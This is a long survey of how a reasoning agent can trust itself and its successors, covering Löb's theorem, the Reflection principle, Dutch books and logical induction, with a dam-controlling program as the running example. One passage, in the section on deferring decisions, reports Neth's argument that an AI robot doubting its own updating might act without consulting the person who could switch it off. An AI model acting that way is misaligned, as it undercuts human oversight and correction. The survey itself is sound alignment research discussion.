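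Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the enlarged system never proves a false statement of arithmetic and never proves that one is assertible. Consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent is a consistent theory, but Weaver's system built on it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. Likewise, a program with the wrong river figure could prove it assertible that a disastrous opening is safe, and act on it. A's new ability to endorse its own theorems therefore gives its engineers no evidence that the theorems are true.

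The problem is harder if B opens the gates itself, because A then has to approve in advance every judgement B will make. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying program could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. His other answer uses levels of assertibility. A statement can be assertible, it can be assertible that it is assertible, and so on. A must show that its goal is assertible at level κ₁, B at level κ₂, and B's successor at level κ₃, where the levels are unspecified numbers, each one less than the last. Ordinary whole numbers can fit any finite stretch of this sequence but not all of it, since they cannot decrease forever. Weaver admits that this is nonstandard reasoning. He sees something similar in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions, and thinks it is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes.

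### Giving up some self-knowledge

Löb's theorem also causes problems for standard logics of knowledge and belief. S4 assumes that whatever a reasoner knows is true, and that a reasoner who knows something knows that it knows it. The second principle, positive introspection, corresponds to the third derivability condition in Löb's proof. S5 adds negative introspection, which means that a reasoner who does not know something knows that it does not. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has both kinds of introspection and assumes that beliefs are consistent. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that all three break down once the reasoner can consider sentences that refer to themselves. In S5, for example, the reasoner would know every statement, true or false.

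Ahrenbach proposes two "Löb-safe" logics. Both keep the principles that knowledge is true, that knowing something implies believing it, and that beliefs are consistent. Both drop positive and negative introspection, for knowledge and for belief. These limits are realistic for a person, who may know a telephone number without being sure that she does. In place of introspection, the stronger logic requires that a reasoner who believes a claim does not believe that it doesn't know the claim. The weaker logic requires only that such a reasoner does not *know* that it doesn't know the claim.

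Dropping introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem but does not remove every problem with self-reference. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a related paradox in 1960, about the sentence "The reasoner does not know this sentence." If the reasoner knew it, it would be true, because only truths can be known, and so the reasoner would not know it. Therefore the reasoner does not know it, and since this conclusion is the sentence itself, we have proved the sentence. Ahrenbach's logics keep the standard rule that the reasoner knows whatever the logic proves, so the reasoner does know it, which is a contradiction.

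This argument does not use introspection, so it applies to both Löb-safe logics if their language can express the sentence. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like reasoners must allow self-referential sentences. The argument does not work for belief, because beliefs can be false. But Ahrenbach's logics do not offer much self-trust about belief either, since they do not imply that a reasoner believes its own beliefs to be true. For knowledge, they do let a reasoner know that whatever it knows is true, and that is where the paradox arises.

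Another approach is to use arithmetic too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. Dan Willard has built consistent systems that include an axiom stating their own consistency. They treat subtraction and division as basic, and cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product, which the usual proof of Gödel's theorem requires. Some of the systems cannot even prove that every number has a next number. Others can prove that every pair of numbers has a sum, but their consistency axiom covers only a restricted method of proof. The systems can still prove suitably translated versions of many theorems of PA. But because their consistency is an axiom, the grounds for believing it have to come from a proof in a stronger system.

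### The procrastination paradox

The inability to prove oneself sound can protect a reasoner from a mistake, as an example from Fallenstein and Soares shows. An agent's goal is to get a certain button pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice at the next step with the same code. The agent reasons that if it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

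The agent's trust in its later reasoning is based only on trust in still later reasoning. The agent would have good reason to wait at each step if some later step gave an independent reason to expect the button to be pressed, but none does. A fixed deadline would solve the problem, because on the last day the agent could not appeal to a later self and would have to press the button. Its earlier selves could rely on this.

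Fallenstein and Soares point out that an agent using ordinary ZFC escapes the paradox because of the Löbian obstacle. In their model, an agent has a default action and departs from it only if it can prove the alternative is at least as good. If pressing the button is the default, an agent that cannot prove its successor's reasoning sound cannot justify waiting, so it presses. They conclude that any good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

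Some of the repairs above fail this test. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain, each system proves the next one sound, so each agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button is pressed, and every agent waits. The systems imply that the chain stops at the number that encodes a contradiction in ZFC, where the last agent would have to press the button itself, but no such number exists. Fallenstein's chain passes because its systems are sound. An agent waits only if its system proves that the button will be pressed, and a sound system proves this only if it is true.

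Replacing proof with probability does not automatically help. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a system that Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle with probabilities has the same problem in almost the same form. A participant in the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* concluded that agents that press the button can be built, but that they lack some of the trust in successors that researchers wanted. Another found the paradox hard to take seriously intuitively. People who put off tasks forever usually do so because they dislike the task, not because they have a proof that they will do it later. Still, the paradox shows how an agent can fail completely at a trivial task when every step of its reasoning looks valid to it.

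### Are we entitled to believe that arithmetic is sound?

Most mathematicians who accept PA also believe that it is sound. It would be odd to accept every theorem of PA while doubting that all of them are true. Some philosophers infer that anyone who accepts PA is already committed to its soundness, or at least entitled to believe it, even without a proof. If that is right, A may be entitled to add the belief that its own system is sound.

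But this belief goes beyond PA, so adding it gives a stronger system, whose soundness is a further question. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens when we keep adding such statements through infinite levels. He found that every true statement of the form "all numbers have property P", where P can be checked by calculation, is provable at some level. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that if each step adds a stronger principle of soundness, every truth of arithmetic is provable at some level.

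To use these results to reach all arithmetical truth, a reasoner would have to know which path of repeated self-trust to take. An infinite level can be described in many ways, and what is provable there depends on the description. In Turing's proof, the truth of a statement is built into the description that makes it provable, so the reasoner would need to know that the statement is true to know that the description is legitimate.

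Leon Horsten defends a more modest form of the entitlement to soundness. On his account, a person who reflects on her acceptance of PA can come to a warranted belief that it is consistent, although the reflection does not justify this belief as a proof or evidence would. This explains why mathematicians are not careless to rely on PA. Walter Dean objects that some people can accept a system without being committed to its soundness. A finitist, for example, accepts only reasoning about particular finite calculations. She may accept each theorem of a weak arithmetic when she sees its proof, but reject as meaningless a claim about everything the system could prove.

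Even if Horsten is right about arithmetic, the entitlement is less useful for A. We trust PA partly because its axioms are clear and mathematicians have long used them without trouble. A's system also contains axioms about rivers, gates and sensors. A program with the wrong river figure could reflect just as carefully on the axioms it accepts and would wrongly conclude that they are sound.

### Beliefs held from outside the logic

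In a forum debate, one participant proposed that a reasoner can believe its logic is sound without expressing that belief within the logic. A reasoner that uses a logic must already assume that its symbols correspond to the world in a way that makes provable statements true. On this view, the logic does not need to prove that assumption. Once A believes this about its system T from outside T, A can accept a proof in T from any source, including B.

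A critic replied that the outside belief gives A a new system, T′, which is T plus the belief that T is sound. A can then trust agents that reason in T, but not agents that reason in T′, which include A itself. The critic also asked what an agent built on this proposal would do differently from the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, and received no design in reply.

The proposer replied that B needs no beliefs about soundness, as long as it produces valid proofs in T. He also objected to treating the outside belief as part of a larger logic, because a reasoner justifying its beliefs this way would need an endless series of stronger logics.

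The response is convincing if B is an assistant that only supplies proofs, as in Weaver's first case. It also works for a gate that requires a proof for each change, as Amin proposes, as long as the proof checker stays fixed. But if B takes over the dam and will later hand it on, B has to decide whether to accept proofs from its own successor. B then needs the same outside belief that A has, and A's belief that T is sound gives A no reason to trust decisions that B bases on more than T.

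## The case for deferring to the opinions one expects to have later

A reasoner that works with probabilities can rely on its later conclusions without proof that they will be true, as long as it expects them to be right often enough. David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that strict reasoning would not allow even this.

Hume's argument starts from arithmetic. The rules of addition are certain, but people make mistakes applying them. Someone who adds a long column of figures should therefore adjust their confidence in the total to how often they have been right before. That adjustment is another judgement by the same fallible mind, so it needs correcting too, as does each later correction. Hume thought each step would take away a little more confidence until none was left, because "no finite object can subsist under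 a decrease repeated *in infinitum*".

Hume did not expect anyone to stop believing things. He wrote that nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe, and that after a second round of checking, our thinking becomes too strained for further doubts to have much effect. This explains why people stay confident, but it doesn't show that their confidence is justified.

### Does repeated checking wear belief away?

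Hume's premise is mathematically false. If a confidence of 95 per cent loses 1 percentage point at the first check, 0.1 at the second, 0.01 at the third and so on, it never falls below 93.8 per cent.

If the losses do not shrink, the result depends on how likely a judgement is to be right when the check on it is wrong. Suppose each judgement in an endless series is assessed by the next. Each is 95 per cent likely to be right if the next one is right, and has a lower probability, b, of being right if the next one is wrong. The first judgement is then right with probability b / (0.05 + b).

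- **If b is 0, the result is 0.** The first judgement is right only if all the others are, as in a bet that pays only if every horse on a list wins. Confidence falls below half after 14 levels.
- **If b is 5 per cent, the result is 50 per cent.** This is what happens to a yes-or-no message that passes down a long line of people, each of whom reverses it one time in twenty.
- **If b is 50 per cent, the result is about 91 per cent.** Endless checking costs only a few points.

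Hume's argument requires one of the first two cases. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument*, suggests that Hume may have had a chain of testimony in mind, and that by "nothing" he meant an even balance between belief and disbelief. But the third case is closer to what happens when people check themselves, since someone who has misjudged their reliability at sums may still have added a given column correctly.

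Millican tests the argument on a person who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the answer is wrong. Her records suggest that she gets such equations right 95 per cent of the time, so insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to her. If she checks the records and finds that the true figure is 97 per cent, her confidence goes up and the insurance is worth only $30. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid had already objected that a favourable second judgement should strengthen the first. Millican adds that after a level or two she will have no records left to consult. If she wants to be surer of the answer, he argues, she should solve the equation again.

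Even an unresolved doubt about her reliability need not lower her confidence. If she suspects that her real reliability is as likely to be 93 per cent as 97, the fair price is still $50, because the two figures average 95 per cent.

### The Reflection principle

A reasoner can average over its possible future opinions in the same way. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for doing so, which he called Reflection. Let P₀ be a reasoner's present probabilities and P₁ its probabilities at some later time. For any claim R, as Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the rule:

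**P₀(R | P₁(R) = x) = x**

The upright bar means "given that". The dam program A should treat its later self as an expert. If it supposes that tomorrow it will think the lake 80 per cent likely to rise, then under that supposition it should already think a rise 80 per cent likely today.

A usually does not know what it will think tomorrow, but the rule still constrains what it may think today. Suppose A will read a gauge upstream at noon. It expects a high reading with probability 30 per cent, after which it would think the lake 80 per cent likely to rise. Otherwise the reading will be low, and it would think a rise 10 per cent likely. By the ordinary rules of probability,

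P₀(R) = 0.3 × P₀(R | P₁(R) = 0.8) + 0.7 × P₀(R | P₁(R) = 0.1).

Reflection lets us replace the two conditional probabilities with 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 0.24 + 0.07, or 31 per cent. A's present probability must therefore equal the average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely it thinks each is. A is certain to change its probability at noon, but the change it expects on average is zero. If its present figure were 50 per cent, it would expect the gauge reading to lower that figure by 19 points on average, and it would have no reason to wait for the reading before lowering it.

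A can therefore be 99 per cent sure that an opening is safe even though a reading from the cracked sluice could lower its successor B's confidence to 20 per cent, as long as A thinks the chance of such a reading is at most one in eighty. Reflection is also consistent with the Vingean principle, since A can defer to B's opinion without predicting what it will be.

### When the principle follows from probability alone

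The standard rule for updating is conditionalization. A reasoner that learns evidence E, and nothing more, should set its new probability for R to the probability it previously gave R on the supposition of E. If a reasoner is certain that it will update this way, Reflection follows.

Suppose two different gauge readings would each make a rise 80 per cent likely. If A knows that it will update correctly and learns that its later probability will be 80 per cent, it learns only that one of these two readings will occur. A's present probability of a rise is 80 per cent given either reading, so it is also 80 per cent given that one of them will occur.

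Briggs's version of the proof assumes that the reasoner knows its own present probabilities, that exactly one of a list of possible pieces of evidence will arrive, and that the reasoner can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right method. The reasoner must also be certain that it will use this method and that what it takes for evidence will be true. In *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, Neth (2023) uses a model in which the evidence is always true. In that model, it is enough for the reasoner to be certain that it will update correctly, and this certainty brings with it any self-knowledge the proof needs. Both proofs also assume logical omniscience, which real reasoners lack.

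These proofs assume that the reasoner is certain it will update correctly. A program that always updates perfectly but gives some probability to a future fault does not have to obey Reflection. The proofs therefore show what follows if A already trusts its later reasoning, not that A should trust it.

### A set of bets that always loses

Van Fraassen had another argument, which does not assume such certainty. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will wake up tomorrow 80 per cent sure of rain in the afternoon. On the supposition that she does, she now puts the chance of rain at only 60 per cent, which breaks the rule. She will buy or sell any bet at a price that her current probabilities make fair. A bookmaker who knows all this arranges the following bets:

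- Tonight he pays her $60 for a ticket that will cost her $100 if it rains. They cancel this sale if she does not wake up 80 per cent sure.
- Tonight they also bet $10 at even odds on her state of mind. She wins if she wakes up 80 per cent sure.
- Tomorrow, if she is 80 per cent sure, he sells her an identical ticket for $80.

If Ruth wakes up 80 per cent sure, the payouts on the two tickets cancel out whatever the weather. She sold at $60 and bought at $80, so she loses $20. She wins back only $10 on the side bet. If she wakes up with any other probability, she loses the side bet. Either way she is $10 poorer, though every bet looked fair to her when she made it. If her conditional probability had been above 80 per cent, the bookmaker would have reversed the bets.

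Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many regard being open to one as a sign of inconsistent opinions. David Lewis used a similar set of bets to argue for conditionalization. Anyone who rejects the argument for Reflection therefore has to explain why Lewis's argument is better.

### Drugs, forgetting and changed standards

Despite the betting argument for it, Reflection is sometimes a terrible rule to follow. In an example from David Christensen, a drug makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. According to Reflection, someone who knows she will take the drug tonight should already be 99 per cent sure that she can fly.

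Forgetting causes a similar problem. William Talbott imagines a person who is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget this dinner. She has spaghetti one night in ten, so she will eventually think there is a 10 per cent chance that she had it tonight. Reflection requires her to assign that probability now, while she is eating it.

Frank Arntzenius gives a case in which nobody forgets anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, they will replace his memories of the trip with false ones of the mountains. They go through the mountains, and on the way he is certain of his route. Yet when he arrives, he will think it only 50 per cent likely that he came this way, because he would remember mountains in either case. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues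 that a reasoner should keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, even if its later evidence no longer does. Dropping them would foreseeably make its beliefs less accurate and expose it to simple Dutch books. On this view, the traveller should arrive still certain about the mountains, and the conflict with Reflection would disappear. The spaghetti eater can't follow this advice, because the belief is already gone, but a program could follow it by storing its conclusions along with its data.

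Briggs adds a case in which the later self has different standards. A student with no settled view about God is thinking of joining a university whose teachers would make her 90 per cent confident that God exists. She should defer to that later opinion if she thinks the teachers would make her sensitive to evidence she now misses, but not if she thinks they would only ruin her judgement. Briggs's account does not cover an education that gave her good reason to question conditionalization itself as the rule for updating beliefs. This gap matters for self-modifying programs, because the account also leaves out a successor whose updating rule is better than the original program's.

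A reasoner who expects to change her mind should sometimes still defer to her later opinion. In a case from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt theirs within three months. Briggs argues that she should lower her confidence now, rather than wait for the contrary evidence, if she expects that evidence to be genuine and her response to it to be sound.

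### Doubting oneself without contradicting oneself

Christensen concluded that bets made at different times prove nothing, because a person whose opinions change is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Briggs thinks this goes too far, because nobody could plan or reason over time if their earlier and later opinions did not have to fit together any better than two strangers' opinions do.

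Briggs instead separates incoherence from self-doubt. A person who believes both that it will rain and that it will not is incoherent, but one who believes that she holds two such beliefs is only doubting herself. She must be wrong about something, but she may have good evidence that she holds them.

To tell self-doubt from incoherence, Briggs keeps the accepted bets fixed and asks whether they would lose in every possible situation, including those in which the person would have had different opinions. Suppose Ruth in fact wakes up 50 per cent sure of rain. She has then made only the first two bets and has lost $10. But if she had woken up 80 per cent sure and the day had stayed dry, the same two bets would have earned her $70, so they reveal self-doubt. Lewis's bets against a person who breaks conditionalization lose in every situation, as long as she cannot mistake her evidence, so they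 reveal incoherence. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (2014) gives a different account of what such arguments show, on which the argument for Reflection fails, but it is less clear whether the one for conditionalization survives.

Neth draws a more radical conclusion, that a sure loss need not be a sign of irrationality at all. Beatrice is about to watch two flips of a coin that she believes is fair. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will fall for the gambler's fallacy, so that if the first flip lands heads, she will become 90 per cent sure that the second will land tails. Otherwise she will update correctly. Scaled up to a $100 stake, a bookmaker first sells her three tickets at prices she considers fair:

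- $2.50 for a ticket that pays $100 if both flips land heads and she commits the fallacy.
- $47.50 for a ticket that pays $50 unless the first flip lands heads and she commits the fallacy.
- $2 for a ticket that pays $40 if the first flip lands heads and she commits the fallacy.

She has paid $52. If she does not commit the fallacy, she gets back $50. If she does, she collects $40 and then sells the bookmaker a ticket for $10. That ticket requires her to pay him $100 if the second flip lands heads, but her first ticket would cover the payment. She loses $2 in every case, even if she never commits the fallacy.

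Neth compares this to buying fire insurance, which leaves a homeowner worse off whether or not the house burns down, but avoids a much larger loss. Neth argues that Beatrice cannot avoid losing money by refusing every bet, because she cannot stop her later self from selling the last ticket too cheaply. This is a fair defence of Beatrice, but a weaker one for a program that can restrict what its successor can do.

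### Correcting for a faulty update

Briggs also offers a rule for reasoners who admit that they may update badly:

**P₀(R | P₁(R) = x) = x − D**

D is how much the reasoner expects x to exceed what its evidence will support, supposing it ends up at x. D is negative if the reasoner expects x to be too low, and zero if it expects no error, in which case the rule reduces to Reflection. Briggs calls the rule Distorted Reflection.

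Suppose Ruth's friend Persi, a magician, will tell her how a fair coin landed. He is so persuasive that she will become certain of whatever he says. There is a 90 per cent chance that he knows the result and a 10 per cent chance that he is guessing. He talks faster when he guesses, but Ruth will not take this into account. If he slowly reports heads, her certainty will be justified. If he quickly reports heads, her evidence will support only 50 per cent confidence. D, the amount by which she should expect her later confidence to exceed what her evidence supports, is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 1) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.05. On the supposition that she will become certain of heads, she should now be 95 per cent sure of it.

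A 10 per cent chance of a fault can matter much more than this if the fault produces a particular answer. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B has a bug that makes it 99 per cent sure every day that the opening is safe. Without the bug, B would reach 99 per cent on only three days in ten. If A learns that B is 99 per cent sure today, the probability of the bug rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3), or 27 per cent. If openings are safe on half of all days, and the bug is unrelated to which days those are, A should be about 86 per cent sure that today's opening is safe. In the flying example, the later opinion comes almost entirely from the drug, so it should barely change what the person thinks now.

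Distorted Reflection follows from the rules of probability alone, so it applies to any reasoner with coherent probabilities. But A has to estimate D using its present opinions about how B might go wrong. If A has overlooked the bug, its estimate of D will not correct for it. D can also be zero when A lacks confidence in B but thinks B is as likely to err in one direction as in the other, as with the doubt about 93 or 97 per cent.

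### Deferring decisions instead of opinions

Reflection has another limitation, even if the later reasoner is excellent. If B is unsure what its own probabilities are, A cannot match B's opinions on every question. When A supposes that B has particular opinions, A is certain, on that supposition, that B has them, but B is not. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, argue that it must still be possible to defer to an expert who has such doubts. They propose that a reasoner defers to someone when it would rather have any decision based on that person's opinions than on its own.

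One of their examples shows how this differs from Reflection. In terms of the dam, suppose A thinks it equally likely that a gate is clear or jammed. If the gate is clear, B will be 90 per cent sure that it is clear. If it is jammed, B will be only 20 per cent sure that it is clear. The average is 55 per cent, but A's own probability is 50 per cent, so Reflection fails. Yet A should let B decide, because B will be closer to the truth than A in both cases. For example, if an action is worth taking only when the gate is at least 70 per cent likely to be clear, A would never take it, while B would take it exactly when the gate is clear.

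The averages can also match when the later opinions are misleading. If B will be 80 per cent sure of whichever answer is false, its probability that the gate is clear will be either 20 or 80 per cent. These average to A's 50 per cent, but B would choose wrongly every time. Matching averages are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions when A checks B.

Dorst and colleagues prove that a reasoner prefers someone else's decisions in this sense exactly when it expects their estimates to be at least as accurate as its own, on every reasonable measure of accuracy. If the expert is certain of its own opinions and the reasoner defers on every question, the new standard and Reflection agree. If the reasoner defers only on some questions, they can still come apart. Suppose there are four equally likely cases:

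| Is the gate clear? | B's probability that it is clear |
|---|---|
| Yes | 100% |
| Yes | 60% |
| No | 60% |
| No | 0% |

When B is 60 per cent confident that the gate is clear, the probability that it is clear is only 50 per cent, so A should not adopt B's figure. But A would still rather let B make any decision that depends only on whether the gate is clear, because the benefit of B's knowledge in the other two cases outweighs the harm from its slight overconfidence in the middle ones.

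Waiting for more evidence can be worse than deciding now if the later errors are frequent or serious. In a case adapted from Neth, Ann may bet on the second flip of a coin with an unknown bias, either now or after seeing the first flip. She can win or lose $1 on a cautious bet, or win $2 or lose $10 on a bold one. Seeing one head would justify a probability of two thirds for another, which makes the cautious bet on heads worth 33 cents and the bold one worth −$2. The same holds for tails. But Ann might overreact and become more than 90 per cent sure, and then she would choose the bold bet. If the chance that she overreacts is 10 per cent, waiting is still worth 10 cents to her. If it is above one in seven, she should bet without looking or not bet at all.

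Neth applies this to a well-known argument about AI. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that under certain assumptions, a robot that is unsure what a person wants will let her switch it off, because it can learn about her preferences from her choice. One assumption is that the robot is certain it will update correctly. If it doubts this, acting without consulting her may be better by its own standards.

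Preferring B's decisions to one's own is also a weaker condition than wanting to leave B as it is. In the four-case example, A would rather let B decide than decide for itself, but it would prefer a version of B edited to report 50 per cent instead of 60. If an action is worth taking only when the probability is at least 55 per cent, the original B would act in the two middle cases and lose on average, while the edited B would not. A therefore defers to B in Dorst and colleagues' sense, but does not trust it in Demski and colleagues' sense, because it would change B if it could.

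## The case that a reasoner of limited power can still trust itself

The arguments for deferring to one's later opinions treat a change of mind as a response to new evidence. But A's doubts about B often come from a lack of time, not from a lack of evidence. A has B's code, so with enough time it could calculate what B will do with a given set of readings.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. We may be unsure of the output because the input was decided by a coin toss we did not see, in which case we can resolve the doubt by looking at the coin. Or we may know the input and the program but not have worked out the result, perhaps because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. We can resolve that doubt by thinking for longer.

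### Why ordinary probability assumes too much

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about calculations. If one statement implies another, the theory requires the second to be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner that obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same applies to every other consequence of what it knows, so the reasoner must be logically omniscient.

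Betting arguments do not help, because they impose the same requirement. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit can take money from anyone who has not, so by the usual definition, anyone who does not know all of mathematics is open to a Dutch book. Some philosophers have proposed applying the rule only once the reasoner has proved the implication. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out, this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when A needs them.

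### Löb's theorem with probabilities

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong showed why a probabilistic reasoner that can describe its own probabilities need not run into a version of the Löbian obstacle. The counterpart of Löb's theorem for such a reasoner would replace "T proves φ" with "I give φ a probability of at least 99 per cent". Under this counterpart, the reasoner could prove "if I give φ a probability of at least 99 per cent, φ is true" only when it could also prove φ.

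The reasoner can prove that 0 ≠ 1, and can prove that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability very close to 1. If it also knows that its probabilities for a statement and its denial add up to 1, it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability far below 99 per cent. It can therefore prove the statement "if I give 0 = 1 at least 99 per cent, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the first half is false. But a consistent reasoner cannot prove 0 = 1, so the counterpart of Löb's theorem is false.

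This argument does not work for a proof system. T can prove that it proves 0 ≠ 1, but it cannot infer from this that it does not also prove 0 = 1, since an inconsistent system proves both. The probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1, so if one is high, the other must be low. Armstrong's argument assumes that the reasoner knows its probabilities sum this way, and that knowledge takes the place of the consistency proof T would need.

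Löb's original proof fails for a probabilistic reasoner at the step that relies on T's ability to prove that it proves something. Such a reasoner can know its own probabilities only approximately, so it loses a little certainty each time it reports on itself. The proof then reaches its conclusion for a slightly stricter threshold than the one in Löb's self-referring sentence, so the sentence itself does not follow.

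This vagueness about oneself is necessary. Consider the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 30 per cent." A reasoner that gives it exactly 30 per cent, and knows this, can see that the sentence is false and should give it zero. A reasoner that gives it 29 per cent can see that it is true and should give it 100. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out in 2013. They required that, for any fractions a and b,

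**if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.**

A reasoner that meets this condition and gives the sentence 30 per cent is certain that the probability it assigns is between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent, but unsure whether it is just below 30. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents the result as a loophole in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, because such a language can still describe their probabilities.

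Their proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but not how to calculate them. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* constructs probabilities of this kind that a program can approach by revising its guesses forever, although there may be no way to tell how close a guess has come. This is still of little use to a program that has to act by a deadline.

Doing without Löb's theorem also has a drawback. In the game of Continue, Quit or Explode, the theorem gave some agents a reason to trust their successors, and other programs can use it to prove that they will cooperate. According to *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, such results do not carry over directly to probabilistic reasoners.

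Another approach starts from the rough estimates that mathematicians make before they have a proof. Near 10 billion, about one number in 23 is prime. If whether a number is prime were independent of whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime about once in 530 cases. The further argument that the two numbers are always both odd or both even raises the estimate. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu call a procedure for making such estimates a heuristic estimator, and suggest that its conclusions may not be subject to Löb's theorem. Unlike a proof, an estimate can be overturned by a new argument. But they had no estimator that met all their requirements, so they did not establish this for any reasoner that someone could build.

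### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction does give a procedure. It can be described as an imaginary market in which people trade shares in mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. The reasoner sets the prices each day and must buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes what it has proved so far.

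The reasoner's opponents are traders, programs that use the prices up to the present day to place orders. A trader's running time on day n may grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses do not. A result is possible if it is consistent with the theorems published so far. A logical inductor is a computable procedure for setting prices that no trader can exploit.

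The logical induction criterion is a weaker form of the ban on Dutch books. A bookmaker who happens to know the 87,653rd digit of π can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no bookmaker can use an efficient method to make profits that grow without limit from such bets while risking only a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor exists for every theorem prover. Their algorithm simulates the traders, taking more of them into account each day and holding each to a budget. It then looks for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. The traders' orders must change gradually as prices change, which guarantees that such prices exist. A trader may not switch abruptly from buying everything at 49.99 cents to selling everything at 50, but has to taper its orders in between.

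Many signs of good reasoning follow from this requirement. If the price of a statement swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must eventually settle. If exactly one of three statements is true and their prices add up to 90 cents, a trader can buy one share of each and be sure of a 10-cent profit once the prover establishes that exactly one is true. A trader who kept getting such chances would exploit the market, so in the long run the prices in each new set of such statements must add up to about $1, even before anyone knows which statement is true.

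The most useful consequence for A is that it can learn to trust a pattern before it can verify each case. Let φₙ be the statement that B's order for the nth test record passes a full simulation of the river. Suppose that each simulation would take a century, that all these statements are true, and that a program can write them out quickly. If A kept pricing φₙ below 95 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share each time, wait for the prover to confirm the statement, and collect the difference. A's price for φₙ on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, although the simulation will not finish until long afterwards. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* compares this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust the formulas of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave no proofs, after checking enough of them.

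An inductor can also come to trust the proof system it works with, within limits. Suppose its theorem prover uses Peano arithmetic, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, the inductor assigns a probability to the claim that no contradiction has a proof in Peano arithmetic of f(n) symbols or fewer. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The inductor reaches similar confidence in stronger systems such as ZFC, if they are consistent, and learns to distrust inconsistent systems long before anyone finds the contradiction.

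But the inductor never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent for proofs of every length. *Logical Induction* shows that if the prover can neither prove nor refute a statement, the inductor's probability for it settles strictly between 0 and 1. The same applies to the claim that B will never give an unsafe order, if that claim is true but unprovable. A can become nearly sure that each order is safe without ever becoming sure that all of them are. Near-certainty about each order is enough to run a dam, as long as someone can still take B out of service.

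### What an inductor expects of its later beliefs

An inductor's prices are the output of a program, so its market can include statements about them. The troublesome sentence about 30 per cent becomes a share that pays $1 if its own price on day n is below 30 cents. Traders buy if the price is clearly below 30 cents and sell if it is clearly above. As the days pass, the price of each new share of this kind comes so close to 30 cents that traders cannot tell whether it will be above or below.

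Let Pₙ(φ) be the inductor's probability for φ on day n, and let Eₙ be the value it expects on day n for some quantity. Let f(n) be a later day, such as day 2n. Garrabrant and colleagues prove first that

**Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ(P_f(n)(φₙ)),**

where ≈ₙ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. This is a version of the averaging rule that followed from the Reflection principle, but the later opinion may now come from further thought alone. The market makes it plausible. Suppose a share in φₙ costs 40 cents today, while the inductor expects it to cost 60 cents on day 2n. A trader can buy the share, and for 60 cents sell a promise to pay whatever the share costs on day 2n. When that day comes, the trader sells the share and uses the money to keep the promise, which leaves a profit of 20 cents.

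As the example of a successor that is always wrong showed, matching averages are not enough for trust. The self-trust theorem goes further:

**Eₙ(φₙ · Wₙ) ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ(Wₙ)**

Here φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and pₙ is any chosen probability. The quantity Wₙ is 1 if the later probability P_f(n)(φₙ) is clearly above pₙ, and 0 if it is not above pₙ. Over a narrow margin just above pₙ, it rises steadily from 0 to 1. The sign ≳ₙ means that if the left side falls short of the right, the shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. If we divide both sides by Eₙ(Wₙ) and ignore the margin, the theorem becomes roughly

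**P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p.**

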